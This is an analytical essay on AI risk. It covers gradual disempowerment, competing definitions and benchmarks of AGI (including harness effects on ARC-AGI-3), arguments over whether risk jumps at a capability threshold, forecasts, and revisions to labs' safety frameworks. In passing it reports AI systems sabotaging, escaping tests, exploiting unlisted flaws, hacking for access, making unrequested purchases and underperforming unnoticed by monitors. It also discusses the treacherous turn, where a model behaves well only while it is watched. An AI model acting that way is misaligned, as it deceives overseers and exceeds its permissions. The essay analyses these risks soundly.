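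The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises an economic objection to the gradual disempowerment argument. If AI does all the work and earns no wages, the income goes to the people who own capital, who can spend it as they like, and governments can tax it. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would also have strong reasons to prevent their own disempowerment, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of it. The post concludes that the convincing versions of the argument depend on either misaligned AI or the concentration of power among a few people. Its rough guess is that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either.

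That seems right about the few dozen most powerful people, but it offers little to someone who owns no capital, whose work nobody needs and whose vote the government can safely ignore. The post accepts that most people could end up in this position without anyone plotting to seize power. An analyst can therefore doubt that all of humanity will lose control and still take the mechanism seriously.

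The post also argues that a slow problem leaves time to understand it and respond. This is true only while people still have the means to respond. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, so workers who wait until the harm is obvious may have lost their leverage by then. But as Christiano pointed out, a country that acts early may fall behind others that don't.

The theory is difficult to test because nobody has observed a society that doesn't need its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues also think that prosperity could hide the loss of influence, which creates a risk of counting every result as support. They propose useful measures, including AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. They don't say which results would count against the theory, but some might. Labour has received about 60%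 of US GDP for over a century. If AI came to do half of all office work and labour's share hardly changed, the economic step of the argument would look weak. If labour's share fell to 40% and governments still responded to ordinary voters as much as before, the political step would look weak.

Deciding when to act is harder still. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. If people handled small failures well, they might not get a medium-sized failure to warn them.

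An organisation can choose its limit in advance instead of waiting for such a moment. The benefits office could require that it always be able to clear the backlog from a ten-day outage within 20 working days, which would mean its staff had to be able to make at least 267 extra decisions a day. If a test showed that they could manage only 200, the office would have staff decide more cases by hand while it still employed people who could teach the others. The 20 days are somewhat arbitrary, but the office would act before an outage forced it to.

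A regulator could run the same test on all forty offices at once and would quickly find the problem with the staffing agency. Nobody has a comparable test for political influence, so governments would have to base their limits on slower and less direct measures, such as labour's share of income. They would have to agree on those limits while voters still had the power to insist on them.

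## How to define and measure a general intelligence threshold

People who set thresholds for general intelligence often measure different things under the same name. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes AGI as a family of related concepts. It cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about the full automation of labour, the date for even odds was 2116.

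An analyst should therefore write the threshold down before looking at any model, in four steps:

1. State the level, including which people the AI has to match and at what.
2. Choose a measure, including who runs the test and what software surrounds the model.
3. State what should change at that level, such as which harms become possible.
4. State what the analysis will do when a system gets there.

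Most published definitions cover the first step, some cover the second, and very few reach the fourth.

### What the main definitions count

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Because of the word "virtually", a system that was brilliant at everything except AI research could satisfy Bostrom's definition but not Good's, and it could not start an intelligence explosion by itself.

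AGI is usually a lower bar. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed a scale whose "Competent" level they think is closest to what most people mean by AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) assess whether an AI matches a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition.

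| Definition | What the AI must do | Must it act autonomously? |
|---|---|---|
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | Far surpass every person at every intellectual activity | No |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Greatly exceed humans in virtually all domains | No |
| OpenAI Charter's AGI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Yes |
| "Competent AGI" in Levels of AGI | Equal the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | No |
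| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI | Match a well-educated adult in all ten domains | No |

These definitions give different results for some hypothetical systems. An AI that does most paid work without supervision but remembers nothing from one day to the next could be AGI under the Charter, but not for Hendrycks and colleagues, who test long-term memory. An AI that matches a well-educated adult at every mental task but waits for instructions at each step would be AGI for Hendrycks and colleagues, but not under the Charter. If an AI beats everyone at everything by a narrow margin, Morris and colleagues would call it superintelligent, but Good and Bostrom would not, because both required a wide margin.

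The choice of comparison group matters as much as the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Google DeepMind's newer framework, uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Suppose one in five people in such a sample can program, and a system programs better than only the weakest tenth of those programmers. The system is at the 10th percentile among programmers but at the 82nd in the whole sample, because it outperforms the 80% who can't program and another 2% who can.

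Definitions based on money are easier to check, but they measure economic results rather than intelligence. METR lists two, $100 billion in profits and 10% growth in world GDP. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the profit figure because the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The Charter's definition has a milder version of this problem. Morris and colleagues point out that a system has to be in use before it produces economic value, so laws or public distrust could keep a very able system below the threshold. Someone worried about model theft would still want to know about such a system.

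### The Levels of AGI table

Morris and colleagues graded performance from 0 to 5 instead of setting a single threshold. An Emerging system roughly matches an unskilled person. Above that, a Competent system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. They also separated narrow systems from general ones, which must reach their level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 they rated ChatGPT as Emerging and general, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman and narrow. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades generality by degree as well, which suits systems that are good at many things but not most.

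In a second table in the same paper, Morris and colleagues grade ways of working with an AI by how much autonomy the AI has. For each, they estimate how capable the AI must be for the arrangement to work and give examples of the risks it introduces.

| The AI's role | Who directs the work | Ability likely to make it work | Examples of new risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A person, who hands over small sub-tasks | Competent narrow AI | Loss of skills, disruption of established industries |
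| Consultant | A person, who calls on the AI for substantial help | Expert narrow AI or Emerging AGI | Too much trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
| Collaborator | Both, as equals | Expert narrow AI or Competent AGI | Attachment to the AI as if to a person, rapid social change |
| Expert | The AI, with human guidance | Expert AGI | Mass loss of jobs, a widespread sense of purposelessness |
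| Agent | The AI alone | Exceptional AGI or superintelligence | Misalignment, concentration of power |

So a scheme built to measure general intelligence already includes roles. Greater ability makes new roles possible, but people choose which role a system gets. A hospital could use an Exceptional system to check spelling, and its main concern would then be the one in the first row. An analyst who knows only the system's level can't tell which row applies. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can give the same model more or less autonomy in the same setting.

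The table can mislead analysts about timing because it shows the ability at which a role is likely to work well, and a company can assign the role sooner. OpenAI's Operator had permission to shop for people when it made its unrequested purchase, though it was far below the 99th percentile of skilled adults at most tasks. An analyst who waited until a system reached the Exceptional level to consider misalignment would have missed that case.

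*Keep the Future Human* (2023) includes autonomy in the threshold, expanding AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". It argues that the danger is greatest where high autonomy, generality and intelligence are combined. This definition suits loss of control, since a system that never acts by itself can hardly escape control. But it also lets a developer stay under the threshold by making a model ask for approval before each action. Someone who stole the weights could remove that step, and the model would cross the threshold without gaining any new capabilities.

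### How an average hides a weakness

Morris and colleagues did not supply a test and hesitated to say what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guessed it would be very high but below 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as a total score of 100% across ten domains, each worth 10%. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that underlies most modern intelligence tests. Three cover what people learn at school: facts about the world, literacy and mathematics. Another three cover keeping information in mind during a task, storing it for the long term and retrieving it later. The rest are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, vision, hearing and speed.

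GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Much stronger models have come out since, but the scores by domain are still instructive. GPT-5 gained 30 points without improving in three domains: speed and the two kinds of long-term memory. Both models scored zero for storing new memories, which is one of the ten requirements, so the totals alone can make GPT-5 look closer to the threshold than it was.

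Hendrycks and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that is perfect in nine domains but has no long-term memory storage, which would still score 90% (9 × 10% + 0%). They compare its condition to amnesia. It might draft a contract well one day and not remember the client the next. They therefore recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to repair the score instead. An ordinary average lets a strength make up fully for a weakness. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages, in which each of the *n* domain scores *s* is raised to a power *p*:

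(( *s₁ᵖ* + … + *sₙᵖ* ) / *n* )^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1 this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more. The case *p* = 0 is defined separately as the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores reduce even more. The table applies these averages to three invented systems.

| System | Ordinary average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Lowest domain |
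|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in every domain | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% in nine, 10% in memory storage | 91% | 79% | 53% | 10% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in memory storage | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first and last systems have the same ordinary average. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one percentage point above the published total) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

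That is a fairer picture of an uneven system, but the stricter figures are less reliable than they look. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is then 16% instead of zero. A replacement a thousand times smaller would have halved that mean, and no experiment can show which number is right.

Requiring a minimum score in every domain avoids this difficulty, and an outsider can easily check whether a system meets it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads Hendrycks and colleagues' definition this way and concludes that the systems tested do not qualify, however high their other scores, because the standard requires parity in every domain. Burnell and colleagues do not use a total score. They divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning and social cognition,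 and place a system on the human distribution for each one. They expect a system above the human median in all ten to do well in many real situations.

Even this test is harder than it sounds. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand (1 in 2¹⁰, or 1,024) would be above the median in all of them. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but most people would still fail. An analyst who wants to know when AI can replace a typical employee should probably set the minimum below the median, at least for faculties the job hardly uses.

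### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

Engineers can also make up for a model's weakness by giving it notes to read or a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create an illusion of generality. Users may not care whether a product's memory is inside or outside the model. Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, show how much such aids matter.

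ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of coloured squares. The player isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out both by trying things. The score compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people needed when they first saw the game, and an AI scores 100% if it matches or beats them on every level. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) reports that the best verified score for a frontier model in March was 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%.

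The low scores came partly from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that scores tripled when the model could keep its reasoning and summarise older material. Zeng and colleagues used a harness that had the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games with the official harness and 95% with theirs. The model's weights were the same in all these tests, but Zeng and colleagues reran the games it did badly on with more reasoning and kept the better result.

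ARC Prize now publishes two results for each model where it can. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses the memory features that the model's developer provides. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with the developer's features. The harness mattered more than how long the model reasoned. Astra scored 96.7% with the developer's features even at the setting with no reasoning, while its scores on the standard harness ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on the reasoning setting.

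Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with the adapted harness by November. It scored 70.3% with the standard harness, a figure Mowshowitz also reported that month. If a government had set a threshold of 80% without specifying the harness, the model would have crossed it only with the adapted one.

Both scores are valid, but the standard harness is better for comparing one company's model with another's. For risk analysis, as in tests of dangerous capabilities, the adapted score is usually more useful because customers and attackers will use whatever makes the model work best. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, partly because outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They add the condition that people in the comparison group should have the same tools. Looking up historical dates online shows an ability to search,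 whether an AI or a person does it.

Even a perfect score does not establish that a system has general intelligence. Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most problems people face at work. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it designs its tests to find what AI still lacks. A low score is therefore strong evidence against AGI, while a high score mostly shows that a harder test is needed.

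### Deciding what the threshold will do

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, its president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had any contractual effect, as it had under an earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

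Brockman's claim is hard to check because he named no level or measure. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, presents it alongside the Charter's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work, but a score on puzzle games is poor evidence about such work. OpenAI has a test of this work, GDPval, but EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company published no GDPval result for Astra. The model may still meet the Charter's definition, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it does.

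The remark changed no contract and triggered no legal check. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the American review of new models is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release. The special precautions around Astra came from its Critical cybersecurity rating, which had a written definition and attached safeguards.

A general threshold could also have consequences if someone wrote them down. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people put it to use, and when it begins to change society. Security measures need to be tied to the first of these, since a model can be dangerous before many people use it. Policies on jobs and education can wait for signs in the economy. Sarma and colleagues also suggest signs that should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI systems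 completing software projects of several weeks on their own or automating more than half of AI research. Agreeing on these signs in advance helps people avoid arguing about them during an emergency. In exercises in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

The regulator of the forty benefits offices could set a threshold of this kind. An AI product might reach it by scoring at or above the human median in all ten of Burnell and colleagues' faculties. An independent tester would measure the product as the offices would buy it, with its memory features on, and give the human comparison group the same tools. The regulator would expect offices to start moving an AI at that level into jobs that nobody had reviewed, because a manager would only have to ask it. Once a product reached the threshold, no office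 could cut staff until it had repeated its one-day test without the AI.

Counting the kinds of casework the AI completes unaided may be a more direct way for the regulator to detect this than using ten medians. If that count gives the same warning sooner, the regulator should use it instead.

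## Whether risk changes at a general intelligence threshold

The regulator's threshold for benefits offices would be useful even if nothing special happened at that level of ability, because it only triggers a check. Many people who write about AGI or superintelligence make the stronger claim that the risks change in kind once AI's general ability is high enough.

With a weak system, an analyst can list possible harms, test for them, and correct the list when something unexpected goes wrong. The risk changes in kind if this cycle stops working, either because nobody could have foreseen the failure or because the failure leaves no chance to try again.

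### The case for a threshold

The case has four premises:

1. A system with broad enough ability can find routes to harm that nobody has listed.
2. Many safeguards work only while the system is less able than its overseers.
3. A system can gain that breadth and overtake its overseers within a short time.
4. Nobody can reverse some of the failures that would follow.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute use chess to explain how an AI could cause harm by a route no one has listed. A person playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to win a conflict with people in the same way, by means people can't predict. Shevlane and colleagues' nine dangerous capabilities, by contrast, are all things people had already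 thought of.

The best-known argument about overseers is the "treacherous turn" from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. An AI whose aims conflict with its overseers' has a reason to behave well while they can stop it, and to act on its own aims only when they can't. A long record of good behaviour would then be weak evidence of how the system will behave once it is stronger.

Bostrom also gives a simple formula for how fast a system improves:

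rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard further improvement is. While people do the research, the effort grows about as fast as the number of researchers and their computing power. Once the AI does most of the research, the effort grows with the AI's ability. If recalcitrance then stays constant, ability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance instead doubles each time ability doubles, the AI improves by the same amount each year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The formula doesn't determine which of these will happen.

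Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI to a space probe to argue that some failures are final. Engineers can test a probe on the ground, but they can't reach it to fix a fault once it is in space. Researchers can likewise practise on AI too weak to kill everyone, but their methods have to work the first time on AI strong enough to do it.

Overseers can go from usually beating an AI to usually losing to it even if the AI improves steadily. In the chess rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% over many games, and the opponent about 9%. If the overseers start 400 points ahead and the AI gains 100 points on them each year, their expected score falls from about 91% to about 9% in eight years. If the AI gains twice as fast, this takes four years.

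Overseers have advantages that chess players lack. They can deny the system access to things it might misuse, which is like starting the game with extra pieces, and they can get help from other AI systems. Much of the disagreement about thresholds is about whether those advantages will last.

### "AGI is not a milestone"

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, deny that any level of capability will bring sudden effects. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose explosion left no doubt that the Manhattan Project had succeeded and quickly affected the war and world politics. They expect AGI to have no such clear moment of success and no such immediate effects, so a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give businesses and governments nothing to act on.

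Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that adoption is slow. Before a technology changes the economy, people have to build products from it, train workers, reorganise companies and settle the rules. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet, and they expect the same for AI. Some barriers are deliberate. However capable an AI is, it can't do the whole job of a medical researcher unless society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society shouldn't and won't allow. They conclude that OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a system, so nobody could test for it in a laboratory.

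Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of catastrophe by separating a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give it. This applies the reasoning behind role analysis to a whole society. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have strong reasons to keep AI under supervision, and they want regulators to add to those reasons where necessary.

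They concede that AI might bring "some discontinuities in impact" if it could improve itself without limit, and they support early warning systems for this. But they point out that definitions of AGI don't measure a system's ability to improve itself. Developers might build AGI that is far from improving itself, or a self-improving system that isn't AGI.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It argues that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive adopters rather than the most cautious. A hospital may take years to approve software that predicts sepsis, but the reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. The study is good evidence of fast adoption but weaker evidence that people are giving up control,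 because the doctor still decides.

Ajeya Cotra put a better objection to Narayanan in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation published in April 2025. AI can't replace every worker until the most conservative employers adopt it, but a catastrophe could begin in one place, for instance with criminals, who won't wait for a regulator's approval. Narayanan replied that analysts should look at each harm separately and ask what else an attacker needs. For biological weapons, Narayanan would rather control the sale of materials than pause AI. This is sound advice for known harms, but it doesn't help with unforeseen ones.

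Capability also becomes harder to distinguish from power once systems can use hacking to get access that nobody gave them, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

### Adoption outside and inside AI companies

Programming is a good test of the adoption argument because AI has quickly taken over so much of it. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account of the study, downloads did not rise to match. In a post that month, Narayanan wrote that many companies had basically reached the point where AI writes all their code. Narayanan also wrote that these companies still needed engineers and shipped software only moderately faster, and that it was unclear whether users had gained anything.

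In the study's most favourable case, 2.8 times as much activity led to about 1.3 times as many releases. If the same relationship held at a larger scale, ten times as much activity would lead to about 1.8 times as many releases. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Some other limit evidently kept most of the extra code from reaching anyone.

AI companies, however, can use their own models for research without waiting for customers or, in most cases, regulators. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what METR's estimate of doubled progress at Anthropic would imply. If better algorithms account for the whole speed-up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before, since they are only one source of progress. A simple model, in which labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, is:

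speed of algorithmic progress = √(labour × computing power)

With the same computing power, labour must rise by a factor of four to nine for algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that the factor must now be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. Cotra compares the tenfold increase to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

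On these figures, ten times the labour gives twice the progress, a loss almost as large as in the software study. The two ratios measure different things, and Cotra's tenfold figure is very uncertain. But the comparison suggests that a large loss of this kind doesn't settle the argument. More software releases don't make programmers much faster, whereas progress in AI research gives researchers a better AI for their next project.

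Whether the gains compound depends on what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though outsiders can't check this against the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Narayanan expects bottlenecks because people will keep the work that is too hard to specify as a task, and because research may stagnate if everyone takes ideas from similar models. Narayanan also warned in September that automating tasks is not the same as speeding up progress, and that faster progress is not the same as recursive self-improvement. METR's estimate, published two months later, suggests that automation did speed up progress at Anthropic, but it doesn't show that the process can run without people.

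In 2025 Cotra asked Narayanan what evidence from inside AI companies would matter, giving the example of a company that rapidly let AI lead teams, decide what to buy and move large sums of money. Narayanan said this would "substantially change" many of his views. Anthropic's published evidence is mostly about the pace of research, so he can remain a sceptic without contradicting himself, but the gap between the two positions has narrowed.

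### Milestones more specific than AGI

Several writers accept that something important could change but don't think "AGI" is a good name for it. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, a strategy in which states would deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They don't use AGI as the trigger. Hendrycks told Lawfare that all-or-nothing thinking tends to get people stuck, and that specific capabilities are often more useful when states need to coordinate. He kept superintelligence because anything that met the definition would plausibly be destabilising.

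When the interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or biological weapons would be enough to trigger the strategy, Hendrycks answered, "It would depend." This ambiguity is a weakness in a plan for deterrence, which works best when rivals know what will provoke a response. "Superintelligence" may describe what states fear well, but they will probably be too late to prevent it if they wait until they agree that it exists.

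Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a cloud that looked like a single point from far away. At that distance, the term was useful for showing people which way to look. In 2026 the best systems are inside the cloud, because they meet some definitions of AGI but fall well short of others. Toner recommends naming the specific milestone and the change it might bring.

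| Milestone | Possible change |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, irrecoverable job losses |
| AI that needs no people for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status | A radical change in how people treat AI |

These could happen years apart and in any order. A labour ministry and a power company would need to watch for different ones.

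Cotra developed the idea of a "self-sufficient AI population" in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. This is a set of AI systems, with all the machinery they depend on, that could keep running and copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips, and build and repair power stations, probably with robots. The milestone would not be reached while people still did the repairs, even if the AI knew how to do them.

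Cotra regards this dependence on deployment as an advantage because people who disagree about adoption have to say so. Cotra expects the AI industry to automate its own supply chain within a couple of years of being able to. The milestone is also directly linked to extinction, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would shut itself down. But it is a poor signal for when to start taking precautions because, as Cotra notes, AI might take control earlier and keep people working for it through manipulation or force.

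### What the November 2026 forecasts concern

The AI Futures Project's latest forecasts also avoid the term AGI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones instead. The first, a Superhuman AI Researcher, exists when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world working without AI. An AI could reach this milestone and still be poor at other work, such as law. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

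Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts have to be this specific. A forecast of when AI will gain an ability is different from a forecast of when that ability will have physical effects, or of when it will be too late for people to change course.

| Milestone | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
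| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz | Somewhat below 50% in 2027 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Planned Obsolescence | Possible by about 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only runs that matched the current speed-up, and a later date when the runs also had to match a smaller speed-up in May.

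METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest single influence on the forecasts, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their expectations had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they inferred from METR's report in November. They have since tried to find out what went wrong with the model but have reached no firm conclusion. They were right to update, but their forecast moved a long way in three months and could move again.

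*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) challenges such forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if task lengths double every four months, AI's performance on real work is about 20 months behind its performance on the benchmark. Naam finds that the gap is growing.

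This is a strong objection to forecasts based on task length. It weakens the November forecasts less, because the forecasters had already looked for other methods by August. They did so partly because nobody knew what task length would let an AI fully replace a programmer. The objection is still a reason to doubt 2027, since a company is unlikely to give up its human researchers for an AI that can reliably do only short pieces of their work.

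### What evidence each premise has

Evidence supports the premise about unlisted routes, though it comes from systems that few people would call superintelligent. GPT-6 Astra used a flaw that testers hadn't given it, and Kimi K3 escaped from its test environment, so the problem already exists. It probably grows gradually. Testers could measure this by listing every route they expect before a test and then calculating the share of successes that took another route. If that share rose steeply with general ability, the case for a threshold would be stronger. The further claim, that a superintelligence would find methods beyond human understanding, rests on analogies such as the one with chess.

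Whether a general intelligence threshold matters for a safeguard depends on how the safeguard works. Monitors that have to detect misleading behaviour may well fail against a more able model, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to notice when Astra underperformed on purpose. A limit of 50 payments a night doesn't depend on outwitting the model, as long as the model can't change the limit. Researchers can test monitors against increasingly able models and record how often the monitors fail. If Bostrom is right about the treacherous turn, a bad result will be more informative than a good one, since a model might behave well only because it recognises the test.

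The premise about speed is the easiest to test in advance, and the two sides come closest to agreeing on it. If AI companies regularly published how fast their research was moving, how much of it people still did, and how much computing power it used, outsiders could see whether the gains were compounding. If the pace stayed near double the old one through 2027, that would count against the fastest forecasts, though a deliberate slowdown could produce the same result. Cotra and Narayanan both support this kind of transparency. Narayanan also calls a fully closed loop of AI research a better target for regulation than superintelligence or computing power, because that is where people could lose their say over AI. Automated AI research is therefore the strongest candidate for a threshold among the proposed milestones, but reaching it depends as much on how a company works as on how intelligent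 its models are.

Some failures, such as extinction, are permanent by definition. More ordinary ones can be permanent too, since no developer can recall model weights after publishing them. But nobody can observe in advance whether a particular AI would cause a permanent failure. Narayanan would rather let society face weaker versions of each problem first and build up defences, and fears that a policy of total prevention would leave people unprepared if it failed. Cotra worries that very capable misaligned systems might cooperate, in which case defences that use AI to monitor AI could all fail together.

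Some parts of the disagreement can be measured or estimated. A company can try to withdraw a model from all its users and time how long that takes. A data centre operator can work out how many days the centre would run if no staff came in. If that number rose from days to years, people would be losing one of their surest ways to stop an AI, whatever it scored on a test of general intelligence.

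## Which risks each starting point brings in or leaves out

Between April 2025 and February 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all changed the lists of risks in their safety policies. All three lists start mainly from capabilities, but the companies disagree about what belongs on them. An analyst therefore can't tell from the starting point alone which risks a company left out, or why.

### What the companies added and removed

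OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion and rearranged the rest. Anthropic made its changes in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

| Change | Reason the company gave |
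|---|---|
| OpenAI stops tracking persuasion (April 2025) | It doesn't meet the criteria, which require severe harm, and many of the problems need solutions across society |
| OpenAI moves nuclear and radiological threats to a list for further research | Nobody can study nuclear weapons development fully outside a classified setting |
| OpenAI splits up model autonomy and tracks only AI self-improvement | The threat models for the other parts are not mature enough |
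| Anthropic adds high-stakes sabotage (February 2026) | Models in wide use inside AI companies could tamper with their successors or with evidence about safety |
| Anthropic removes radiological and nuclear weapons | None |
| Anthropic removes references to cyber operations | None |

Williams and Freund suggest, as a guess, that Anthropic may have come to think the risks it removed from its policy were unlikely to end in catastrophe. They also point out that cyber operations had never been a formal category. The old policy mentioned them only as a capability under "active assessment", so Anthropic did not remove a threshold when it dropped them.

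Google DeepMind took the opposite approach to OpenAI on persuasion, adding a harmful manipulation threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that would likely cause severe harm.

OpenAI's decision is easier to examine than Anthropic's because OpenAI published five criteria for tracking a risk. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and as new if people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. A chatbot that tipped an election could change a country for years without killing anyone or causing a financial loss that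 could be calculated.

The same criteria exclude other risks that this definition of severity might include. A blackout caused by a weak model may not count as new, since bad software could have caused one in 2021. Gradual disempowerment is too slow to meet the speed criterion, at least until it is too late to reverse. An analyst can often predict which risks a list will omit by checking a few such cases against its criteria.

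Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over OpenAI's changes, with some praising the clearer categories. A company may also address a risk elsewhere if its list leaves that risk out. OpenAI now addresses persuasion by banning users from political campaigning and lobbying and by investigating misuse. Anthropic likewise says that its usage policy and its research on social effects cover concerns outside its scaling policy. But rules for users do little if the company itself, or someone who has gained control of the model, does the persuading.

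### How persuasion differs in tests and in ordinary use

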